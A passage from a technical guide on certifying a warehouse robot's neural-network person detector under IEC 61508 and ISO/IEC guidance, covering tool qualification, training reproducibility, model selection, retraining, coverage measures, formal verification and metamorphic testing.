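| Script that ranks the checkpoints | T3 | It determines which weights go onto the robot |
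| Script that counts misses in the final test | T2 | It can hide a bad network but can't make one |
| Graph compiler | T3 | It produces the program that runs on the robot |

An assessor might object to the row on data version control, because the standard gives configuration control tools as an example of T1. That example fits a tool that stores source code, but the definition matters more than the example. In the talk *IEC 61508*, EL-Sayed (2024), an engineer at the certification company UL Solutions, similarly criticises the T1 class because its tools need no qualification or risk analysis, even if their errors would affect safety.

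### How training differs from compiling

The team has to assess how much the project relies on each T2 and T3 tool and how the tool could fail. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation. This evidence can be a history of successful use in similar applications, a documented validation, or both. EL-Sayed points out that the 2010 edition does not scale these demands with the SIL.

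A compiler can meet these requirements because its input specifies what its output should do. If the source code stops the robot below 4.8 metres, a tester can run the compiled program at 4.79 and 4.81 metres, and a reviewer can compare the machine instructions with the source line. Different correct compilers also produce programs that behave alike. The input to training is a set of labelled images, the network code and some settings. None of these determines what a particular weight should be, so two correct training runs can end with completely different weights.

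Faults in training software are also easy to mistake for ordinary weaknesses in the model. Suppose a script mirrors half the images to add variety but leaves their bounding boxes unchanged. Training still runs and the loss still falls, but not as far. The team sees a mediocre detector and concludes that it needs more training images.

The team can validate the parts of the software that have a known right answer:

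- Calculate the loss for a few images by hand and compare it with the program's value.
- Check the gradient by shifting one weight θⱼ by a small amount h in each direction. The result of [L(θⱼ + h) − L(θⱼ − h)] / 2h should match the program's gradient for that weight.
- Draw the boxes on the images after mirroring, cropping and recolouring, and look at them.
- Load one set of weights into a second framework and compare the scores for the same images.

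These checks show that the software carries out the training procedure as documented, and they would have caught the mirrored images. They cannot show that the procedure produces weights that detect people, which a tool's specification doesn't guarantee anyway.

Frameworks change several times a year, and each new version needs qualification. For a new compiler, The 61508 Association suggests rebuilding an earlier release of the product and comparing the test results. The equivalent for a framework is to retrain an earlier network. Results differ by chance between training runs even without an update, so the team has to compare several runs from each version.

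### Certified inference and uncertified training

ISO/IEC contrast off-the-shelf TensorFlow for training with certified TensorRT for conversion. This is consistent with their comment that verified software is relevant for inference but not for data collection, and that a team does not need it for every step of model development.

The distinction is sound for software that runs on the robot. According to The 61508 Association, a tool's run-time component becomes a safety-related element if it ends up in the product. A builder who ran the detector inside the training framework would therefore have to justify the framework's run-time code as safety software. This is a strong reason to convert the network first. The builder should also check that the certificate covers the exact version and the robot's processor.

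The distinction is too lenient as a rule for development tools. A fault in the labelling tool reaches the robot through the weights just as a rounding fault reaches it through the compiler, and the T3 definition makes no exception for early steps. ISO/IEC warn that both systematic and random errors can occur during training, and recommend countermeasures in that phase instead of relying on later tests alone. They also recommend confidence from use as a technique for AI development, which suits a framework with many users. But most of those users build products in which a slightly worse network harms nobody, so they may never report the faults that matter for a protective stop.

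Training on rented computers adds another risk. ISO/IEC warn that someone could manipulate the training data there so that the network passes the usual tests but misbehaves on specific inputs. They suggest removing parts of the network that stay inactive on clean data, then briefly retraining it on protected local data. Because this retraining changes the weights, the team has to do it before selecting and testing the network.

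### The tool requirements in Annex H of Edition 3

Edition 3 replaces the three classes with a risk-based scheme. IEC's list of changes in the final Part 3 includes new requirements for offline support tools in Annex H. The annex is normative in IEC's 2025 draft, so a project that claims conformity must follow it. The details below come from EL-Sayed's 2024 description of the draft, and the published text may differ.

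The user of a tool starts with its *impact class*. TIC3 is for automated tools that can introduce errors into a safety function, TIC2 for tools that can fail to detect them, and TIC1 for tools whose errors have negligible impact compared with human error. Only TIC2 and TIC3 tools need qualification. The user then asks how the project would notice the tool's errors:

- *TD1*: checks on the tool's direct input or output detect them.
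- *TD2*: checks on data derived from the input or output detect them.
- *TD3*: the project applies neither kind of check.

Together with the tool's functional safety impact, which appears to follow the SIL, these give the minimum level of confidence, from TUS 1 to TUS 4. For TIC3 tools, the draft has these values:

| Safety impact | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | TUS 1 | TUS 1 |
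| 2 | None | TUS 1 | TUS 2 |
| 3 | TUS 1 | TUS 2 | TUS 3 |
| 4 | TUS 1 | TUS 3 | TUS 4 |

The robot's training framework is a TIC3 tool with a safety impact of 2. Its direct output is a file of weights, which nobody can inspect for errors, so the team cannot claim TD1. Running the network on test images produces derived data, which the team could use to claim TD2. An assessor might reject that claim, because the test reveals a training error only if the error causes misses on those images. The framework would then need TUS 2 instead of TUS 1, and a team that plans for TUS 2 avoids the dispute.

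At TUS 2, six kinds of evidence are highly recommended: a usage plan with the tool's classification, user documentation, an assessment in the project's own environment, configuration management, a usage history, and a process for handling known problems. Evidence of how the makers specified, designed and tested the tool is only recommended. A popular open-source framework can supply much of the highly recommended evidence, since it has manuals, a public list of bugs and a long record of use. At TUS 3, the makers' specifications and verification records become highly recommended, and few open-source projects keep such records to the standard of a safety project. The scheme is therefore fairly easy to satisfy for a detector at SIL 2 but much harder for one at SIL 3.

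### Whether a training run can be repeated

Configuration management should make it possible to reconstruct any baseline. For compiled software, this means rebuilding the program from its source. The robot's team could meet the requirement by keeping the weights file, since a copy is identical to the original, but if the team can't also reproduce the training, it will struggle to investigate a fault. If it corrects 300 labels, retrains, and finds that the detector now sees a worker it used to miss, it can't tell whether the corrections made the difference or whether retraining on the old labels would have done the same. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (2022) treats reproducible training as vital for testing and debugging.

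Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. A program draws these from a generator that starts from a number called the *seed*, so fixing the seed fixes them. The rest comes from rounding. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on that order. These differences grow over hundreds of thousands of training steps.

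Experiments with the networks and libraries of 2020 and 2021 showed that the arithmetic alone could make results vary considerably between training runs. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports training one image classifier 50 times with the same seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of the accuracy with the same seed was 74% of that with different seeds. The variance, which adds across independent sources, was about 55% as large. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports that random effects in low-level libraries could matter as much as changing all the starting weights.

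Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, repeated identical training runs with six popular networks on three data sets. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) summarises the results. Deliberate randomness changed a network's accuracy by up to 10.8%, even after the researchers excluded the weakest models. With that randomness removed, the hardware and software alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and accuracy for a single class by up to 52.4%. The single-class figure is the most worrying for a safety function, because a person detector depends on one class, and a good overall score could hide a large change in it. In the literature survey by Pham and colleagues, only about one paper in five used repeated identical runs to measure the variation.

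The tools have improved since then. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) cites a method that records the random events of one run and replays them in the next. The method reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly. According to the same paper, PyTorch's guidance is that training can be repeatable on one platform and one release with suitable seeds and settings, but that exact results are generally not guaranteed on a different type of graphics processor or in a different framework version. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) reports that a people-counting product for public transport already used repeatable training on graphics processors.

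The robot's builder can therefore repeat the training exactly for as long as it keeps the computer. The builder should record the seeds, the settings, the driver and library versions and the processor type, and store a working copy of the whole software environment. Ten years later the processor may no longer be available, and the stored weights would then be the only exact copy of the detector.

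A repeatable run does not make the training method reliable. Training with seed 17 may produce the same good network every time, while seed 18 produces a poor one. Fixing the seed hides that difference, which will reappear when the team adds images and retrains.

### Networks that score alike and behave differently

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues used the term *underspecification* for pipelines whose networks score alike but behave differently, because the training data and the score do not determine which of many possible networks results. They trained 50 image classifiers of the same design on the same data and changed only the random seed. The standard deviation of the classifiers' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary held-out images and more than ten times as large on coarsely pixelated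 versions.

For the robot, failing lamps or a scratched lens could have an effect similar to the pixelation. Several candidate models might each miss 1% of people in the usual test but differ widely in how many they miss in poor light, and the team could not tell from the usual test which model was better.

Coakley and Gundersen have since measured the spread of scores on a much larger scale. They ran 186 experiments with image classifiers and time series models, each with 100 seeds, for a total of 18,600 training runs. The scores were often not normally distributed. Larger image classifiers produced fewer outliers than smaller ones, but their scores were spread just as widely. Among image classifiers, a design's average score did not predict how much its individual runs varied. They conclude that the choice of a model should not be based on average performance alone.

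They also criticise studies that rely on three to ten runs. If one run in twenty goes badly wrong, a team that trains five networks has only a 23% chance of seeing it happen.

The robot carries one fixed set of weights, so a bad training run that the team recognises and discards harms nobody. Variation between runs becomes a safety problem when someone uses evidence from one run to justify another, for example by arguing that a retrained network needs little testing because the pipeline produced a good one last year. The experiments are evidence against approving a pipeline in this way. An assessor can approve a particular weights file, but each new file needs its own evidence.

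### Choosing one network out of fifty

Training many candidates is sensible because they vary so much, but picking the best one makes its validation score look too good. Suppose the team trains fifty networks, each of which would miss exactly 1% of people in the long run, and compares them on a validation set with 2,000 people. Each network should miss about 20 people, give or take a few by chance. The team picks the network with the fewest misses, so its measured miss rate will probably be below 1%, even though it is no better than the others.

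If F(k) is the probability that one network misses at most k people, and the networks make their errors independently, the probability that the best of the fifty misses at most k is

1 − (1 − F(k))⁵⁰.

For ten misses, F is about 0.01, so a network that the team had named in advance would have a 1% chance of appearing to miss 0.5% or less. The best of the fifty has a 41% chance. On average, the winner misses 10.8 people, or 0.54%, although it is no better than the other 49. With 2,000 new people, it would miss about 20.

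Real networks trained on the same images share many of their misses, which reduces the effect. A larger validation set helps as well.

| Situation | Apparent miss rate of the best of fifty | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people, independent errors | 0.54% | 1% |
| 2,000 people, of whom every network misses the same 0.6% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 20,000 people, independent errors | 0.85% | 1% |

The validation set also often fails to identify a network that is actually better. If one of the fifty has a true miss rate of only 0.8%, it ranks first about one time in ten, assuming 2,000 people and independent errors. Otherwise, the team picks a network that scored better by chance.

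The distortion does no harm as long as the team uses the validation score only to choose a network. The miss rate in the safety case must come from the sealed test set, which played no part in the choice. That set becomes less reliable as evidence if the team uses it repeatedly. Suppose the pass limit is 12 misses among 2,000 people. A network that truly misses 1% passes about 4% of the time. If the team responds to each failure by submitting the next-best network, the chance that at least one of ten such networks passes is about one in three. After a failure, the independent group should therefore replace the test images or tighten the limit to account for the number of attempts.

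The team should also write down its selection rule before training starts. Otherwise it can see from the results that network 31 does well on kneeling workers and then decide that kneeling workers were the main concern. The choice of statistic matters too, because Coakley and Gundersen cite an experiment with older types of classifier in which two reasonable ways of measuring performance gave a different top three with a probability of 94%.

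A rule for the robot could read as follows:

1. Train fifty networks with the listed seeds and settings, and keep a record of all of them, including failed runs.
2. Reject any network that exceeds the miss limit in any listed condition or in the stress tests.
3. Of those that remain, take the one with the fewest misses in total.
4. If two are level, take the smaller one.

Using the conditions as limits and ranking the networks by the total avoids some of the effect of luck. People are most at risk in a network's worst condition, but a single condition contains far fewer people than the whole set, so luck would affect a ranking by worst condition even more. The tie-break follows an ISO/IEC recommendation to use smaller models if they meet the other objectives, because large ones can be excessively sensitive to their input. Morikawa and Matsubara, who adapted a car industry process model to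 machine learning, would likewise have the design documents fix the number of layers, the type of optimiser and the type of learning data, and have the team keep evidence for each step.

### Freezing the weights

The team has to freeze the chosen network before the sealed test, because the result is valid only for the exact version tested. The freeze covers the weights, the converted program, the score threshold and the code that resizes and normalises the images. The test report then lists the checksum of each file.

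Two common machine-learning practices conflict with this. After choosing the best settings, many teams retrain on the combined training and validation images to use all the data. This produces a network that has never been compared with any other. Retraining is acceptable if the selection rule provides for it and the sealed test comes afterwards. The second practice is adjusting the threshold after seeing the test results. A lower threshold would find more of the people the detector missed, but it would then have been set partly using the test images.

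The model stays frozen after delivery because TR 5469 rules out learning during operation for a safety function. Machinery law has its own rules for products that keep learning after sale.

### Retraining as a modification

When someone wants to change the detector, perhaps because the warehouse has introduced new work clothes, the modification clause of IEC 61508-3 applies. As The 61508 Association describes it, someone submits a request that states the scope of the change, the reason for it and the hazards it may affect. An impact analysis identifies the affected software and documents and the lifecycle phase to which the team must return. After approval, the team makes the change, reverifies the changed and affected modules, and revalidates the system to the extent the SIL requires. The plan must cover every copy in service, so the builder needs to know which weights each of its robots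 runs.

The clause applies to released software, and the standard also requires an impact analysis for changes during integration testing. The fifty training runs before integration testing need only ordinary configuration management, not an impact analysis for each run.

Retraining is not the only change that counts.

| Change | What stays the same | What the team has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New images or corrected labels | Library, network code, distance module | Training, selection, conversion and all tests of the detector |
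| New framework version, same data | The same parts, and the data | The same work, plus the qualification of the framework |
| New compiler version or numerical precision | Original weights | Conversion, comparison with the original network, tests on the robot's processor |
| New score threshold | Weights and scores | Counts of misses and false stops, tests of the complete stop function |

The third row follows the guide's treatment of compilers, where any change in optimisation level is a significant modification. ISO/IEC ask for a careful analysis of the possible loss of performance when a team compresses a network, for instance by reducing the precision of its numbers.

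Impact analysis reduces retesting for conventional code. If a programmer changes how the distance module rounds its result, a tool can list every module that uses the result, and the tests of all other modules remain valid. The analysis also reduces retesting for the robot as a whole, because new weights do not affect the inference library or the network code. It does not reduce retesting within the detector, because each training step changes nearly all the weights, and nearly all of them contribute to every score. Some teams retrain only the last layers, which leaves most of the weights unchanged, but every detection still passes through those layers. Retraining therefore always leads to the full revalidation that Morikawa and Matsubara described.

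### Forty people the old version would have seen

Comparing total scores can fail to show any effect of retraining. If the old and new versions of the detector each miss 100 of the same 10,000 people, and 60 of these misses are shared, their totals are equal even though the new version misses 40 people whom the old one detected.

| | New version detects | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version detects | 9,860 | 40 |
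| Old version misses | 40 | 60 |

Both versions miss 1% of people, so a report with only the totals would show no change. But the new version misses 40 people whom the old one detected. If they are spread evenly over all conditions, the change may be harmless. But suppose 200 of the 10,000 people wear cold-store suits, and the old version missed two of them while the new one misses twelve. The miss rate in the cold store has then risen from 1% to 6%. The workers there have also learned from experience that the robot stops for them, so they may be less careful than newcomers.

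*Regression validation* means repeating earlier tests after a change to check whether anything has stopped working. ISO/IEC consider it applicable to AI and recommend it when a team develops a model in repeated learning cycles. They let the extent of revalidation depend on the impact of the change. New weights can affect every detection, so the team has to run all the tests. For regression validation, the team also compares the old and new results person by person.

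For the robot, the team could set limits before retraining on the total miss rate, the miss rate in each condition, and the number of newly missed people. A reviewer should also look at the recordings of all the newly missed people. Reviewing forty recordings takes an afternoon, and the reviewer may notice that many of the people are carrying ladders, even if no limit has been exceeded.

The team should compare the 40 new misses with the number that appear after retraining on unchanged data with a new seed, repeated a few times. If these runs typically produce 35 new misses, the new images probably explain very little of the 40. If they typically produce 5, the new images have caused most of the 40, and the team should investigate why.

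Failures found in the field should become permanent test cases. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose that every confirmed failure that led to a new certification become a mandatory scenario in the retest, and that the certifier approve in advance a range within which updates may vary. Their framework is conceptual, and they have not tried it on a robot. The rule about past failures is still easy to adopt, provided the team records the situation again with different people. If the team uses the original recording for both training and testing, the network will pass by having memorised it.

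Regression validation has a statistical limit too. If none of 3,000 people is newly missed, the team can be 95% confident that the new version newly misses fewer than one person in a thousand. PL d would allow the detector on its own only one miss in two million approaches. The comparison can therefore catch a serious deterioration, but it cannot show that the old version's safety argument still holds for the new one.

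A builder who needs to improve detection in one condition without risking the others can also keep the old network on the robot and add the new one beside it. The robot stops if either network detects a person, so it still stops for everyone the old version detected. In the example, it would miss only the 60 people whom both versions miss. This confines the change as an impact analysis is supposed to, and it doesn't require the two networks to be independent. However, the false stops of both networks add up, and the processor has to run both within the 0.3 seconds available. A longer reaction time would increase the required detection range, and the old network would need new tests at the greater distance. The arrangement may work for one urgent correction, but after three or four updates the robot would frequently stop for objects such as coat racks.

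## Verifying the trained model against its requirements

The robot's team now has a frozen network and a list of requirements to verify it against. Several familiar measures of test quality fail for the detector because its structure does not resemble the structure of the problem. Testers of ordinary code rely on that resemblance, usually without needing to state it.

### When code and requirements no longer correspond

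ISO/IEC (2024) distinguishes tests that follow the structure of the problem description from tests that follow the structure of the software. In conventional software the two structures correspond to some degree, which makes testing efficient. For example, if the requirements for the distance module cover two people approaching at once, and the programmer wrote a branch for that case, a test with two people runs that branch. If every requirement has its tests and some branch has still never run, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there, and the team can act on any of these.

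Testers use coverage measures to find such gaps. *Statement coverage* is the share of statements that the tests execute, and *branch coverage* is the share of branch outcomes that they execute. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For the decision "stop if a person is close or a camera has failed", three tests are enough: one with neither condition true, one with only a person close, and one with only a failed camera. IEC 61508-3 highly recommends full statement coverage from SIL 2 upwards and MC/DC at SIL 4.

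Most data-driven models lack this correspondence. According to ISO/IEC, many existing techniques, including some in the functional safety standards, therefore become inefficient or do not work at all. No part of the robot's network handles crouching people the way a branch handles two people, because the network applies the same multiplications to a photograph of a crouching worker as to one of an empty aisle.

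### One photograph executes all the code

A typical feed-forward network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results, replaces negative sums with zero, and repeats these steps for the next layer. Nothing in that sequence branches on the data, so a single photograph of an empty aisle executes every statement. The test report would show 100% statement coverage before anyone had tested the network on a person. *DeepXplore* (2017), the paper that started research on coverage for neural networks, found that ten randomly chosen inputs executed every line of the Python code for each network in the study.

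Statement coverage is still useful for the code around the weights. Detectors usually finish with a routine that removes duplicate boxes, and its loops and comparisons depend on the image. A test set without people might never run them. The robot's team should report coverage for that routine, for the code that resizes images and for the inference library, and state that the figure is not evidence about the weights.

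### Counting neurons instead of statements

*DeepXplore* proposed neuron coverage as a replacement: the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes this measure as the counterpart of statement coverage. At first it looked far more demanding than line coverage, because a standard test set of 10,000 handwritten digits covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

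By contrast, *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites work in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons, and adds that testers could still find failures in unusual cases after coverage had reached 100%. The networks differed, and probably the thresholds too. But since coverage can be 58% for 10,000 images and almost 100% for 25, the percentage means little until a team justifies its threshold, which no hazard analysis supplies.

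Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018). In their basic version, a neuron in one layer plays the part of the condition and a neuron in the next layer plays the part of the decision. Two images cover this pair if:

- the condition neuron is active for one image and inactive for the other
- every other neuron in its layer keeps the same state
- the decision neuron also switches

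Two neighbouring layers with 1,000 neurons each have a million pairs of neurons between them. Two real photographs will almost never differ in the state of just one neuron in a layer, so a tool has to construct the images. The analogy with the distance module is also weaker than it looks, because the module decides whether to stop, while the decision in the network is whether some internal number is positive, a number that appears in no requirement.

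### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Early papers supported the new measures by showing that coverage-driven tools found many errors. Most of these were *adversarial examples*, images with small deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong output. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2019) argued that the search for adversarial changes had found the errors and that coverage had contributed little. Its first experiments with natural inputs found no strong correlation between a test set's structural coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified.

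Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They added a term that rewards varied neuron activity to existing attack algorithms, so that the generated images would raise coverage. With higher coverage, the images exposed fewer errors and looked less natural, and the network's answers were spread less evenly over the classes. A team that set a target for neuron coverage could therefore end up with a less useful test set than if it had ignored coverage.

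Later measures avoid thresholds but have problems of their own. Neural Coverage (NLC), published in 2023, measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary and how they vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows that NLC can fall when testers add tests. If two tests produce the outputs +10 and −10 in one neuron, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5. NLC's inventors suggested updating the value only when it rises, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a different order lowered the value by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing, which is a large part of what a safety plan needs a coverage measure for.

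One alternative that Kim and colleagues mention is Input Domain Coverage, which counts combinations of features in the inputs and correlates strongly with fault detection. It is close to the pairwise coverage that the robot's team already uses for its data. For the weights, coverage of warehouse situations is the better figure to give an assessor, because the team can understand and fill a gap in it, such as the absence of kneeling workers under failing lamps.

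### Proving a property by hand

Tests only sample the possible inputs. *Formal verification* shows by calculation that a property holds for every input in a region, or finds an input that violates the property. The user supplies the network, the region and the property.

Take a tiny network with one input x, which describes how much someone has darkened or brightened a photograph of a worker, from −1 to 1. Two neurons compute

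a₁ = max(0, x) and a₂ = max(0, −x),

and the detection score is

s = 1 − 0.4(a₁ + a₂).

alabsystems' *ny*, an open-source verifier, comes with a test network that computes the same sum, which is simply the size of x. The robot's threshold is 0.5, so the property to prove is that s > 0.5 for every x between −1 and 1.

*Bound propagation* uses the input range to calculate a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. Since x lies between −1 and 1, each neuron lies between 0 and 1. Their sum is at most 2, so the score is at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Because this bound is below the threshold, it neither proves the requirement nor reveals a fault. The sum can never actually reach 2, because one of the two neurons is always zero, but the method misses this because it tracks each neuron's range separately.

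One remedy is to *search*, by splitting the region and calculating the bounds again for each part.

| Range of x | a₁ | a₂ | Score is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Both halves stay above 0.5, and together they make up the whole region, so the property holds.

The other remedy is to use better bounds. For any z between −1 and 1, max(0, z) lies on or below the straight line (z + 1)/2. Applying this to both neurons gives

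a₁ + a₂ ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels out, which gives a lower bound of 0.6 on the score without any splitting. With a threshold of 0.65 the property would be false, and the verifier could report x = 1 as a counterexample, since the score there is 0.6.

Leading verifiers combine straight-line bounds with splitting. In a deep network, the lines leave some slack at every neuron, and the slack accumulates from layer to layer, so the verifier has to split repeatedly. Fifty neurons that could be either active or inactive allow up to 2⁵⁰ cases, about a million billion. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody expects a method that is fast on every network. They speed up the search by cutting away parts of the region that need no further work. If time runs out before the search finishes, the team still doesn't know whether the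 property holds.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost, with fixed time limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results, from July. The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding counterexamples in 1,182. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 3,108.

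The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on some of the networks.

| Task | Parameters | Input values | Properties | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 |
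| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The size of the input region is a bigger obstacle than the number of parameters, since VGG-16 is already larger than most detectors that would fit on a warehouse robot. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The indoor benchmark, which is the closest to a robot's conditions, allows the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre, but a robot's camera moves much further whenever a wheel rolls over a cable. The two sets of small photographs are harder than average because they exclude the cases that a basic method could prove.

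Developers can train a network to make proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to tolerate changes of 2 steps on the 255-step brightness scale of each pixel, classifies 83.5% of the test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved the tolerance for 66.0%. For a network of the same design that has to tolerate 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. A robot would be less safe if its network were easier to prove tolerant of pixel noise but missed many more people.

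### Proofs about detectors

A detector is harder to verify than a classifier because it outputs many boxes. The VNN-COMP benchmarks have included a small detector, cut down from YOLOv2, since 2023. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the property to be proved, which is that at least one box must still identify the same object with sufficient confidence after any change to the pixels within the permitted limits. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of 72 cases, and two other tools proved it for 52 and 40. A fourth tool, NNV, reported 71, but one of its methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so an assessor would have to ask which method produced each result. The benchmark moved to the main track in 2026.

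The property suits a protective stop quite well because it allows additional boxes and fails only if the object disappears. But it does not limit how far the box may shift. The team would have to add that limit, because the robot uses the lower edge of the box to calculate a person's distance.

The images are also only 52 by 52 pixels. A 640 by 640 colour image has about 150 times as many values. The only benchmark of that size in 2025 came from the aerospace industry. It had six properties, and the two tools that solved it found a counterexample to every one.

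A verifier can report a proof that is wrong. The 2025 competition included 50 deliberately false properties, and two verifiers reported proofs for 18 and 12 of them. The organisers counted these reports as errors only when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth in checking the counterexamples, so rounding may be the cause. Ladner and colleagues explain that many verifiers implicitly assume exact arithmetic, whereas networks run with rounded numbers. The robot's converted network uses 8-bit numbers, which are rounded far more coarsely, so a proof about the original network doesn't carry over to the robot unless the team also bounds the difference between the two networks. Under IEC 61508 the verifier is a T2 tool because its errors can hide a defect, and it needs the assessment required for that class.

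### Which of the robot's requirements a team could prove

A verifier can work only with requirements that have a mathematical form.

| Requirement | Mathematical form | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| The module that compares distances sends a stop signal below 4.8 m | A condition on a few numbers | Provable for every input, since this is conventional code |
| A detection in a recorded image survives noise of up to 2 steps per pixel | A small range for each pixel | Provable for small detectors, likely to time out at full resolution |
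| A detection in a recorded image survives a brightness factor between 0.8 and 1.2 | One free number for the whole image | Better, because there is only one input range to split |
| The converted network's scores stay within 0.05 of the original's | Two networks with the same input | The 2026 problem format can express it, but 8-bit arithmetic adds difficulty |
| The network detects kneeling workers between 6.4 m and 4.8 m (part of MR-1) | None, because no formula describes all images of kneeling workers | Testing |
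| It does so in at least a share p of approaches | A frequency in the real warehouse | Statistics |

Each property that can be proved of the network covers only a small region around a recorded image. A thousand proofs cover a thousand such regions and leave the images between them unverified. When a worker in dark overalls takes half a step in front of a pale floor, the pixels along the edge of the body change by a hundred intensity levels or more, so the new image is far outside the region around the old one.

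Some researchers try to avoid this problem by placing a second network in front of the first. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and another network estimates that distance from the image. The verifier must show that the estimate stays close to the chosen value across a range of distances and surroundings. Of 21 such properties, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and refuted 12 in 2026. For the robot, a network that generates images of workers in aisles would allow a proof about physical distances in the warehouse. But the proof would hold only for images the generator can produce, so testing would again be needed to check whether real kneeling workers look like those images.

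It makes sense for the team to try the brightness property on a few dozen recorded detections near the 4.8 m limit, since any counterexamples would be useful immediately. But the team will have to verify MR-1, the requirement that protects people, by testing.

### Tests when only a label gives the right answer

Every test needs a *test oracle*, a source for the correct result. For the distance module, the oracle is the requirement that the module send a stop signal at 4.79 m. For the detector, somebody has to look at the image and draw a box, so a mistake in the label becomes a mistake in the test. The annotators' time also limits the number of tests, and ISO/IEC consider it infeasible to prepare enough labelled cases to test every outcome.

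The team can still derive its tests from the requirements. Each condition listed in MR-1 becomes an equivalence class, such as kneeling workers in dark overalls under failing lamps. Since nobody can confirm that the network treats all members of a class alike, the team needs many different people in each class. It should also report results for each class separately because, as ISO/IEC warn, a single summary metric can obscure safety problems.

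Boundary values come from the limits in the requirements: people at exactly 4.8 m, at the highest walking speed, in the dimmest permitted light, with only the smallest body part visible that the labelling policy counts as a person. Programmers often make mistakes at such limits because they easily confuse "less than" with "at most". The network contains no such comparison, but the limits are still worth testing because detection is hardest there and small errors matter most.

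Suppose the camera is 1 m above the floor, points straight ahead and has a focal length of 600 pixels. The feet of a person at distance d appear 600/d pixels below the horizon, which is 125 pixels at the stop distance of 4.8 m. If the network draws the lower edge of the box 5 pixels too high, the software calculates 600/120 = 5.0 m, and the robot keeps going until the person is about 4.6 m away. At 2 m, the same error changes the result by only 3 cm, so tests at close range would not reveal the problem. The team can compensate by raising the configured stop distance to allow for the largest box error the requirements permit.

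Passing these tests shows that the network meets its requirements in the cases tested. The results cannot be used to estimate the rate of dangerous failures, because the team chose the cases for their difficulty, and estimating a rate requires cases in the same proportions as in service.

Simulation and *back-to-back testing* also reduce the need for annotators to supply correct answers. A simulator records the position of each person it places in a scene, including feet hidden behind a pallet, but the results are only as good as the simulated images. Back-to-back testing compares the outputs of two systems, so people need to examine only the disagreements. ISO/IEC ask the team to assess how independent the systems are, and warn that systems built from the same training data are likely to share gaps in safety-relevant scenarios. On the robot, a laser scanner running beside the camera would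 be a better comparison than a second network. If the scanner detects an object about as wide as a pair of legs and the network detects nobody, somebody should review the recording.

### Metamorphic tests

A tester who doesn't know the right output for an image may still know how the output should change when the image changes. If T is a change to the image x, and T′ is the matching change to the boxes, a *metamorphic test* checks whether

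f(T(x)) ≈ T′(f(x)).

The test needs no label. ISO/IEC list the method among the ways of searching for data that upset a network's stability. These relations would suit the robot:

| Change to the input | Expected change in the output |
|---|---|
| Mirror the image from left to right | Boxes move to the mirrored positions |
| Darken the image slightly | Everyone detected before is still detected |
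| Insert a pallet well away from the person | The person's box stays where it was |
| Insert a second person | One more box, and no box disappears |
| Take the next frame, with robot and person approaching each other at full speed | The calculated distance falls by about 0.32 m |

The last relation works on any recording from the warehouse, so the team can check it on far more images than it could label. If the network detects a person in one frame, misses them in the next and detects them again in the one after, it has almost certainly missed somebody who was there. The team can check the other relations on the validation set, which keeps the test set sealed.

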